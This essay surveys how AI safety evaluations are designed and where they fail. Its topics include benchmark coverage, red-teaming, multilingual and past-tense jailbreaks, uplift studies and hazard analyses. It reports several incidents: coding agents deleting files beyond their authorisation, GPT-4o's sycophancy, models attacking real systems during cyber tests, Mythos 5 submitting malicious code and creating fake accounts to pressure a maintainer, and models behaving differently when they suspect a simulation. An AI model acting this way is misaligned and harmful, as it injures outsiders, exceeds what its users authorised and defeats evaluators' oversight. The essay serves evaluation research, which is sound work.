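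Real attackers are more limited than the one in this calculation. They have budgets, they can get caught, and many of them reuse attacks that have worked before. STRIDE is well suited to familiar attacks because Microsoft based its table on the kinds of flaw it had already had to fix. Microsoft also advises that a partial defence is much better than none if it raises the attacker's costs or gives defenders time to notice. For example, the help desk could call customers back on the number in their account before resetting anything. A determined thief might take over the phone number too, but that would take more time and risk alerting the customer.

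## How AI evaluation suites choose what to test

An AI developer can choose tests by starting from the product or from the harm it could do. Official guidance on running tests mostly starts from the model's abilities.

### Four choices behind a score

To assemble an evaluation suite, a developer lists what the model should do, finds or writes tasks to represent each item, decides how to score the results, and sets a pass mark. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces the US standards agency's January 2026 draft, describes a similar sequence in which evaluators define their objectives, select benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them), run the tests, then analyse and report the results. In comments on the draft, Princeton University researchers noted that it concentrates on measuring what models can do, and argued that accuracy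 alone is not a sufficient objective. A best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes (NAAIMES, 2026) also mostly covers tests of how well models perform certain tasks.

The developer's picture of the product can affect all four choices. The list of abilities usually comes from product plans, so a company that expects adult programmers to use its model may never test how the model responds to a ten-year-old. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue that developers test general-purpose AI against an unstated picture of a typical adult, and that their testers look for failures they can imagine happening to themselves. This is plausible, but the paper's evidence is a collection of reported harms, not an inspection of companies' test suites.

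Evaluators often reuse old tasks, and the NAAIMES document is written for people who do this. Reuse saves work and makes models easier to compare, but the new suite also omits whatever the original designers left out.

If an agent tries to do something harmful and fails because it isn't capable enough, a carelessly designed scoring rule will count the result as safe. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for coding agents, gives only partial credit to earlier benchmarks whose safety scores include such failures.

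A system can pass an evaluation even when the tests exposed a harm. Suppose an agent has to complete 90 tasks out of 100, and completes 95. It passes even if it deleted somebody's only backup during five of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that no established mechanism exists for checking developers' decisions about acceptable risk before a release. Some companies judge a new model by how much risk it adds to that of existing models, so one company's release could loosen the standard for the next.

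### A coding agent from two starting points

A coding agent is an AI model and its surrounding software, which together can edit files, run commands and use the network on a programmer's computer. The illustrative table below compares tests based on the agent's intended jobs with tests based on what its actions could affect.

| Job | Test drawn from the job | Test drawn from what the agent could affect |
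|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug | The project's own tests pass | Other teams' programs that use the same code still work |
| Tidy a folder | The temporary files are gone | Every file that somebody might need is still there |
| Change a database's structure | The new structure works | Customers' records and the backups are intact |
| Add a software library | The program runs | The library is genuine and won't attack the people who run the program |
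| Finish a long task overnight | The task is finished by morning | The agent hasn't run up a large bill or overloaded somebody's website |

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents, in casual language, to clean up a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and one, named .env.old, held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four products tested deleted the passwords. A suite that checks only whether the agent finished the job can still give such a run full marks.

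The full experiment had 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, using six models. Three of the four products exceeded the user's authorisation in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. The fourth, OpenHands, asks before continuing, and exceeded it in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product, so a developer who tested only the model would have learned little about how often the finished agent exceeds its authorisation.

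Qu and colleagues also found that Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of a set of paired scenarios when the instructions didn't say what it had permission to touch, and in 0.0% when a paragraph spelled this out. Real users rarely write such a paragraph. A tester who includes one, perhaps only to make the scoring fair, gives the agent the knowledge it was missing and can remove the problem from the test.

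These percentages don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary work. The researchers kept only scenarios in which a scripted reckless agent set off more traps than a scripted cautious one, and they tested without the automatic permission checks that some products offer. Their benchmark also depends on its own list of traps, since a run counts as overstepping only if the agent sets off a trap planted in the scenario. To avoid relying on their own imagination, they based each of the 24 kinds of trap on at least three outside sources, such as security catalogues and reports of real incidents.

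Tests in the right-hand column take more work to run. A test can confirm that the rubbish has gone by looking for two files, but to confirm that nothing else has changed, it has to record the whole folder before and after, along with every command in between. There is also no clear limit to what these tests could cover, because a change to widely used code can affect almost anyone. Still, coding agents probably need more of them. As late as October 2026, *V³AST-Bench* said that existing benchmarks covered only a limited part of the risks in real coding work.

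### A review of 210 safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks are supposed to fill the right-hand column. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examines 210 benchmarks from conference papers and preprints to find out which risks they cover. It sorts them by whether people who test AI are aware of the risk each one covers, and whether anybody understands that risk.

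| Category | Aware? | Understood? | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Yes | Yes | 170 | Toxic language in response to established prompts |
| Known unknowns | Yes | No | 33 | New ways around a model's safeguards |
| Unknown knowns | No | Yes | 5 | Self-driving software in unfamiliar road scenes |
| Unknown unknowns | No | No | 2 | Unexpected behaviour when several models interact |

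Eighty-one percent of the benchmarks test for harms that people already know about and understand. The five "unknown knowns" concern problems that researchers had documented in other fields but safety testers had mostly ignored.

The count of 33 "known unknowns" may overstate how widely researchers search. Yu and colleagues describe some of them as looking for new examples of risks that people already understand. HarmBench is one of the 33, although its set of harmful requests is fixed. Finding a new wording that gets a model to write malicious code is useful, but it doesn't reveal a new kind of harm.

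Some classifications are odd. For example, one of the five "unknown knowns" is a 2017 paper on children's rights and big data, which appears to discuss ethics rather than present a benchmark.

Probably no one can code "unforeseen" reliably, because a person who writes a test has to foresee something, if only what a bad answer would look like. The label also depends on the date. One of the two benchmarks in this category was included partly because it revealed sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Developers now know about sycophancy, so an identical benchmark written today would be a "known known". The review codes this benchmark as using fixed data and single questions, like most of the "known knowns". The count of two is therefore close to what the definition guarantees, and is weak evidence of how hard researchers are looking.

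A coder could more easily judge whether a procedure can reveal something its designers didn't list. Having a person read conversations and write down anything worrying can do this, unlike a multiple-choice test.

The benchmark labels also call for caution because one author assigned them and another checked them, which is likely to produce more agreement than two people labelling separately. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey that sorted agent benchmarks into ten risk categories, acknowledges a similar problem with its own labels. They matched a language model's 99.1% of the time, but the model had already seen them, so the figure probably overstates their reliability.

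Yu and colleagues say that their exact counts show trends rather than precise measurements. They stopped adding benchmarks when new ones no longer revealed new patterns, so the 210 they included are neither a complete set nor a random sample. Each benchmark counts once, however many developers use it, and the counts exclude tests that companies keep private.

Other results from the review are easier to trust because they require less judgement. For example, 186 of the benchmarks use fixed data, and 143 test only a model's answer to a single message. Only 72 list the risks they leave out. Readers of the other 138 cannot tell whether the designers considered a missing harm and excluded it, or never thought of it.

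### Automated attackers and the harms on the list

Developers also test models by red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Several recent studies report that automated attackers find more weaknesses than people do, faster and more cheaply. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, accepts these results but argues that human testers are still needed. The studies measure how thoroughly an attacker searches a set of harms that developers chose in advance. An automated attacker can try a million wordings of each request on the list without testing for a harm that isn't on it.

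Gaikwad compares this to the early history of cryptography. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems mainly by their mathematics. Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud in 1993 and found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation and human procedures. Better automated codebreaking would not have revealed those weaknesses.

To test part of the argument, Gaikwad took 100 requests from HarmBench and put them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose weights are public, in English and in machine translations into five other languages. Another model judged whether each response was safe. Gaikwad dropped the 25 requests about copyright because they turned out to measure ability. The model would reproduce English song lyrics, for instance, but couldn't write fluent Yoruba. That left 75 requests in each language:

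| Language | Unsafe responses out of 75 |
|---|---|
| English | 0 |
| Tagalog | 5 |
| Hindi | 7 |
| Yoruba | 7 |
| Bengali | 8 |
| Swahili | 8 |

Of the 375 responses in other languages, 35 (9.3%) were unsafe. Gaikwad reports a 0.0013 probability that a difference this large from English would arise by chance. That calculation treats the 375 responses as independent, although they came from the same 75 requests. But the difference doesn't depend on pooling them. Even in Tagalog, which had the fewest failures, five requests that had not failed in English did fail. If the two languages were equally risky, all five would fail in Tagalog rather than English only once in 32 times.

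The experiment, which Gaikwad calls an existence proof, has other limitations. No Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba responses, bad translations could have caused some of the failures, and larger or newer models may behave differently.

The test also supports a narrower conclusion than the argument needs. Every harm in it was already on HarmBench's list, but the list lacked the other languages. Once Gaikwad added them, an automated search on a laptop found the failures in about two hours. A person therefore had to widen the search, but automation worked well afterwards. The test doesn't show that native speakers would have found harms that an automated attacker could not. Gaikwad says that comparison could refute the argument, but did not carry it out.

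### Why test results differ from use

An omission from the list is only one reason a model can do well in testing and badly in use. Bengio and colleagues call this difference the "evaluation gap", and much of their evidence concerns tests that cover the right subject but measure it poorly. In multiple-choice tests, for example, models can sometimes use a shortcut to pick the right answer. Some models can also tell when they are being tested and may then behave differently.

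Good scores can also fail to predict what happens with real users. Bengio and colleagues describe one study in which models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed. In another, models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous medical responses across more than 300,000 real interactions.

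Evaluation suites can have blind spots because people use general-purpose models for so many things that testers cannot anticipate every way the models could fail. Testers can miss even a familiar harm if a request is worded in a way they didn't expect. For example, researchers have bypassed models' safeguards just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

The warmer models show that some surprises come from poor tests rather than gaps in the developer's list. A developer could have put "gives unsafe medical advice" at the top of that list and still missed the problem by testing with exam questions.

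### Tests that start from a route to harm

Developers derive some tests from possible harms rather than intended uses. The largest AI companies, for example, test whether their models could help someone develop biological weapons. They begin with a loss, such as many deaths from a released pathogen, work out how somebody could cause it, and test whether the model would help with any of the steps. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

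Tests for dangerous abilities usually follow from a company's safety framework, a document that sets out which abilities the company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Cyberattacks are a common subject of these tests. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, an ability that both defenders and attackers can use.

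A model's knowledge matters less than what a person can do with it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, therefore want developers to measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to somebody's ability to cause harm. They recommend comparing people who have ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. They define the uplift ratio as

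U = performance with the model / performance without it

If 4 out of 40 people complete a laboratory task without the model, and 12 out of another 40 complete it with the model, U is 3. If nobody succeeds without the model, a single success with it makes U infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has made something newly possible. An infinite U is a sensible alarm, but in a small study it could easily be a false alarm, because zero successes among 40 people is consistent with a true success rate of about 7%.

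OpenAI says it will track whether its models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats, and Anthropic says it will track whether its models "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the companies measure this assistance in incompatible ways, and that existing studies have too few participants or lack a proper comparison group.

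Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a real pathogen, so they use a safe task that resembles the dangerous one. Someone has to decide which steps of the dangerous task matter and how to imitate them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a substitute only if results on it predict results on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25, a low bar that could leave three quarters of the variation unexplained.

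This testing is strong evidence that AI developers check more than whether their products work. But the companies' lists of dangers are short and focus on catastrophes, so a developer can test thoroughly for biological weapons risks without testing whether a coding agent deletes the wrong file.

### Searching without a fixed list

One way to find problems that nobody has listed is to start from the system's design. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, gave a language model a list of the tools an AI agent could use, such as searching contacts or transferring money. They asked it to work out which sequences of actions a user might set off and how each could go wrong. For example, an agent might find two people with the same name and pay the wrong one without asking, or use an outdated account number. The language model then turned these sequences into test cases.

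Chen and colleagues tested whether existing benchmarks covered the new cases. They wrote a safety rule for each existing case, kept a small set of rules that covered every existing case, and added those rules to the agent's instructions one at a time. They counted a new case as uncovered if the agent still acted unsafely after receiving every rule. Across three benchmarks and 12 simulated workplaces and services, more than 20% of the new cases were uncovered.

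That figure describes only the generated cases, not all possible dangers, and the main experiment used small, older models. An agent could also fail because it ignored a rule that did cover the case. Even so, the study is a good argument for working from the design. Its list of tools resembles the parts list in an FMEA, and using that list revealed dangers missing from benchmarks people had written specifically for safety.

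Records of real use can show testers what people actually ask for. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, refused 80.6% of test requests for sexual content and 84.8% of those about violence or extremism, which looks like a small difference. But sexual content made up 5.93% of a large collection of real conversations, and violence or extremism only 0.79%. The estimated rates are

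(1 − 0.806) × 0.0593 ≈ 1.15%

(1 − 0.848) × 0.0079 ≈ 0.12%

or nearly ten times as high for sexual content. (The paper's main table exchanges the refusal rates and the final estimates of these two categories, but its appendix has them the right way round.) The calculation assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the ones in the test, and it can only weight categories that somebody has already named.

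Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark that begins with a group of people, American teenagers who ask chatbots about their mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell short of the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time, but the estimated potential harm was about 14 times greater for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. Testing the models alone could not have shown this difference. The estimates depend on rough assumptions about how often teenagers have these conversations, and they do not count real injuries.

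Outside testers can bring knowledge that the developer's staff lack. In open-ended red-teaming, they can follow up anything that looks wrong, and some companies pay members of the public who report new weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues write that outside teams may notice different problems from a company's own testers, but often have less access to the model. The results also depend on who is in the team and what instructions they receive, and a red team may find nothing even when a danger exists.

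Open-ended search is hard to compare with benchmark testing because it produces no obvious score. Gaikwad proposes measuring how quickly testers find kinds of harm that nobody had catalogued. This would reward a wider search, although testers could raise their score by splitting one harm into several, just as hazard analysts can.

### "Intended purpose" in European law

The EU's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, according to the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documents. Providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using them for that purpose.

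Providers must also assess "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. But they have to judge what is foreseeable, and a team that has never met a certain kind of user may fail to foresee what that user will do. Some failures also involve no misuse. If a coding agent fails when a programmer asks it to tidy a folder, the programmer was still using it as its developer intended.

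A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the EU takes a different approach to the most capable ones. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which Bengio and colleagues list among the new instruments of 2025. Signatories agree to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

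They also agree to look for other large-scale risks by considering the model's abilities, its tendencies and how people could deploy it. They describe how each risk could lead to harm, and their testing must include an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour. The code combines a list of harms with a study of the model itself, but it covers only very large-scale risks, so an agent that deletes one company's passwords would probably fall outside it.

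## AI failures that evaluations missed, and analyses that start from harm

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update had done well in most of the company's tests, but it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

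### What OpenAI tested before the release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the tests OpenAI ran before the release, none of which tracked sycophancy. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared datasets, covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health.

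After spending time talking to the model, some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and good metrics, and it released the update. It later said this was the wrong decision.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As with the parking brake that released when the air conditioning started, the problem came from the combination. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, but had no measure of sycophancy to apply.

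The user trial was unlikely to make up for this, because it also counted thumbs-up ratings. A model trained to please people will tend to do well in a trial that measures how pleased they are. Both the training and the trial relied on the environment assumption that people are better off with the answers they like.

An average can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose agreement does serious harm in 2% of conversations, and flattery raises approval from 70% to 75% in the other 98%. Even if every user in the harmful conversations disapproved, overall approval would rise from 70% to 73.5%. In practice, many of those users would probably approve, since the model had just told them they were right.

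### A known risk without a test

OpenAI writes that its testers had noticed "a blind spot in our other evals and metrics". The metrics did have this blind spot, but the company already knew that sycophancy was a risk. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

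OpenAI therefore had the requirement but no release test for it. An engineer could have found the gap without making a new list of harms, by checking which test covered each line of the Model Spec, the company's own description of its product.

Some details do fit the blind-spot explanation. The release-blocking tests were mostly designed for dangers from users with bad intentions, but a sycophantic model can also harm someone who means well. OpenAI also says that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. The tests had not kept up with this change. But the change mainly affected the severity of a risk that OpenAI already knew about. The failure seems better explained as a known risk left untested, as with the small leaks that experts had analysed before Three Mile Island.

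After the withdrawal, OpenAI said in its own account, published about a week after the release, that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B test looks good and the only evidence of a problem is indirect or a tester's judgement. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models early, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using people's feedback. The sycophancy tests check for the failure that had just occurred, so the greater weight on testers' judgement has a better chance of catching a different one.

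### Models that acted on real systems during tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. As is standard in such tests, they ran without the safeguards against hacking in Anthropic's released products.

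Anthropic initially found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as severe. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames both poor operational security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

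The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately allowed internet access in a similar exercise that July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Actions |
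|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that harm resulted, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

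The table is a poor guide to how often each model would behave this way. Some agents found and reused accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. AISI points out that the mistake doesn't explain every case, because agents sometimes exceeded their scope even when they had the instructions they needed.

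In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have and worked around restrictions on access to data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less severe than the earlier ones. They are still relevant because some happened during ordinary work inside the company, where nobody had set the model a hacking challenge.

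### Evaluation as a source of harm

AISI's account partly supports the view that evaluators had treated testing as measurement and overlooked the harm it could do to outsiders. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and the test would show what a capable attacker could do. It isolated them from the rest of its own infrastructure, but did not anticipate that they would use the connection against real people. Much like a resident beside a railway track, the project's maintainer was exposed to a loss but had no say in which losses counted.

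However, AISI had considered the risk of internet access and judged it acceptable for earlier models. AISI admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time and no longer is.

Anthropic's four incidents are more like the Warsaw landing. The test was safe only if nothing an agent did could reach a real system, and that assumption was false. People had recognised that the test needed to be isolated, so they failed to check a safeguard more than they failed to imagine a danger.

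*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) gives a more general reason why testing AI can be dangerous. A conventional program that fails a test stays the same until a programmer changes it, but an AI agent can make a new plan, try another tool or delegate work to another agent within a single run. Evaluators often specify the goal but leave the method open, so repeated attempts push the agent towards any route that works, including one that leads outside the test. Lu concludes that an evaluation can turn from passive measurement into optimisation.

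A test can also be riskier than ordinary use, because evaluators may not yet know what a newly trained model can do and may switch off safeguards to see behaviour that the safeguards would suppress. Lu's main recommendation is an outer boundary that keeps working when evaluators relax the controls inside it. Some of these protections can be simple, such as a network rule that blocks the public internet even if nobody understands what the agent plans to do.

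Lu also recommends an independent check that each control has its intended effect. Such a check would probably have revealed the accidental connection in Anthropic's tests. At AISI, it would have confirmed that the internet connection was working as intended, so somebody also had to question whether the connection should exist. By October, AISI (2026) was stating that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected".

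Lu wrote after these incidents and does not report an experiment, so the article can't show that evaluators should have foreseen them. One way to judge is to apply STPA to the test itself. Suppose the loss is harm to somebody outside the test, and the evaluator is the controller. The analysis below is illustrative and has the benefit of hindsight:

| Evaluator's action | When it is unsafe | What went wrong |
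|---|---|---|
| Connect the agent to the internet | The agent might act against outsiders | AISI allowed it deliberately; Anthropic's tests had it by mistake |
| Tell the agent what is off limits | The evaluator leaves this out | AISI did not rule out deceiving people or misusing the connection |
| Set the task | The agent sees no permitted way to succeed | Some of AISI's prompts wrongly gave this impression |
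| Stop the run | The evaluator acts too late | AISI stopped its runs within an hour of an alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier |

An analyst could have written these rows before the tests, without detailed knowledge of the model. The first row depends on listing harm to outsiders as a loss. An analyst who listed only damage to AISI's systems and inaccurate results could have filled in a similar table and kept the internet connection.

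### Finding out how a model will behave

A list of unsafe actions cannot show how readily a particular model will take them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues studied this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). They recreated the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue with simulated tools that could not reach the internet. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the situation.

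With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the test. But even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every observed run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they had said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people.

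This is worrying for developers who test a model's judgement by asking it questions. Mythos 5 could score well on questions about the same situation in which it went on to attack, even if the developers had used a harm-based analysis to choose the subject.

Replacing the real internet with an imitation protects outsiders, but a model that recognises the imitation may behave differently elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, from this experiment because it showed too much awareness that it was in a simulation for them to trust the results. They also suspect that Opus 5.5, which didn't attack, did better partly because it thought its conduct might be under test. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that its surroundings are simulated, but good behaviour in a simulation is harder to interpret.

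### STPA and FMEA on an image generator

Some researchers have tried to find hazards in AI systems with the methods that safety engineers use for trains and aircraft. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both FMEA and STPA to a system that turns written descriptions into pictures. They gathered information from interviews with eight people who developed or evaluated such systems and from workshops with 15 artists. They then analysed the preparation of the training data, the combination of the model with its safety filters, and an artist's use of the product:

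| Part of the analysis | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Using the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals are a coincidence, since the researchers did not try to make most of the lists complete. Using both methods, the researchers found that a filter meant to remove foreign words from the training data might also remove new English words, or words that only some social groups use. The model would then serve those groups badly. They had not seen this problem discussed widely for image generators.

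FMEA found the hazard from a list of data-processing steps, without starting from any harm. This is a good counterexample to the strong claim about design-derived analysis, at least for this kind of hazard. STPA also found problems between teams, such as the ethics staff sending their filtering requirements to the product team too late. The FMEA missed this because it listed the steps of the process but not the people who decide how to carry them out.

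The same researcher led both analyses, so ideas could easily have passed from one to the other. No one on the team had ten or more years' experience in safety engineering. To validate the results, the team compared them with published work. They acknowledge that full validation is hard because the failures have not yet happened.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, later applied STPA to three systems: a statistical model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses, and an image generator for storyboards. They found that the method's main steps carried over to AI, but they changed the inputs. The losses they considered included loss of privacy, creativity and diversity as well as injury. They drew the boundaries of their analysis around the work of developing and using each system, because developers control the data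 and the design but have much less control over what a model learns.

The control structure could also change depending on how a system is used. The sepsis warning is advice if a doctor may ignore it, but it becomes a controller if the hospital requires doctors to act on it. Rismani and colleagues added a kind of cause that they say STPA does not usually consider, in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a system can do faster than its safeguards change. Their evidence that these additions help comes from their own experience with the three cases. They didn't give the same systems to a team using ordinary STPA.

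### Three methods applied to an AI developer

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed the risk of loss of control at a generic company that uses its own AI agents to write code. They reconstructed the company from laws, research and what real developers have published. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes to the company's systems in time to prevent serious harm.

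They wanted complementary methods that would reveal hazards from interactions. They rejected numerical risk estimates because there is no accepted way to divide a loss of control into steps, and no past catastrophe of this kind from which to calculate a rate. They set aside FMEA because it focuses on parts that fail, and fault trees because they assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

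These reasons are sensible, but they come from arguments about the methods, not from trying them on this company. The case against fault trees is also weaker than it looks, since Williams and Clark had already shown how to put unsafe control actions into one. Carlucci and colleagues chose STPA and two other methods:

- STECA (systems-theoretic early concept analysis) checks a description of how an organisation should work for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback.
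- FRAM (the functional resonance analysis method) looks for ordinary variations in people's work that could combine to cause harm, even if nothing has failed.

STECA produced about 50 items. Among the clearest were four duties with no named owner in the public record: maintaining the rules on access, assessing catastrophic risks, pausing or restricting an AI system, and reporting incidents. The sources also list someone with authority to widen a system's deployment but no one with authority to narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues note that companies may have owners for these duties without disclosing them.

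By the definitions used for trains and web shops, STECA is closer to a design-derived method than to one that starts from harm. The analyst compares each part of a description of the organisation with a template of what a working control loop needs. This comparison reveals the missing owner because the template comes from outside the description. STECA does for an organisation roughly what Ladkin wanted a completeness check to do for FMEA and fault trees.

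With STPA, they identified eight hazards, including safeguards that do not match a model's actual abilities. One unsafe control action was stopping an agent too late, because either the company's decision procedure was slow or the warning arrived late. With FRAM, they described how a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation alongside its code may confirm the explanation instead of checking the code. They also reported discarding two ideas from the FRAM analysis that didn't hold up, which few studies of this kind do.

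Carlucci and colleagues describe substantial limits to their analysis. It relies on public documents, which describe how people are supposed to work, whereas FRAM is meant for observing how they actually work. Another team could draw a different control structure from the same sources and find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest some of the scenarios. They did not rank the results because they had no data on how often any of them happen, and they have not confirmed that any of the hazards occur in practice.

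### Whether the lists have predicted anything

None of these three studies reports that a hazard on its list later caused a failure in the system it analysed, but some of the listed hazards resemble later events. In 2023, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues listed requirements that reach the product team too late. When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update two years later, its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process. In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues listed safeguards that lag behind a model's abilities and a stop command that comes too late, and both fit AISI's incident the following month.

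These barely count as predictions, because the researchers were analysing different organisations and different uses of AI, and entries this general would fit many incidents. Late communication between teams, for example, is a hazard in almost any large company. The 2014 analysis of a Rolls-Royce engine control system is a better standard for prediction, because it described specific causes of failure, and Thomas and Van Houdt report that similar systems later failed in that way.

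Carlucci and colleagues might also have missed the part of AISI's incident that mattered most to the maintainer. They drew their boundary around the developer and concentrated on two losses, of proprietary information and of control over internal systems. They left harm to society to a separate, higher level of analysis, with good reason, since mixing the levels would have made the results too vague to use. But an analyst who followed their example would ask what an agent could do to the company, and might overlook the malicious code sent to somebody else's project.

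None of the studies compared its results with those of an evaluation suite for the same system, either. Carlucci and colleagues write that testing a model's abilities or conduct would not have revealed their findings. That is probably true, mainly because their findings concern staff, procedures and delays, which such tests are not designed to measure. It doesn't show that their methods would find more of the failures that actually happen. Conversely, no control structure would have revealed that Mythos 5 would sometimes ignore an instruction not to attack.

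A fair comparison of these analyses with ordinary tests would take little time to start. Each of the six analyses of the image generator took Rismani and colleagues 10 to 12 hours, so all 94 entries took 60 to 72 hours once they had gathered the information. Before a release, a developer could commission similar analyses, run its usual tests, and seal both sets of results. A year later, people who did not know which method had produced each warning could compare the warnings with the failures that users had reported. Investigating the warnings that had not come true would take the most work.
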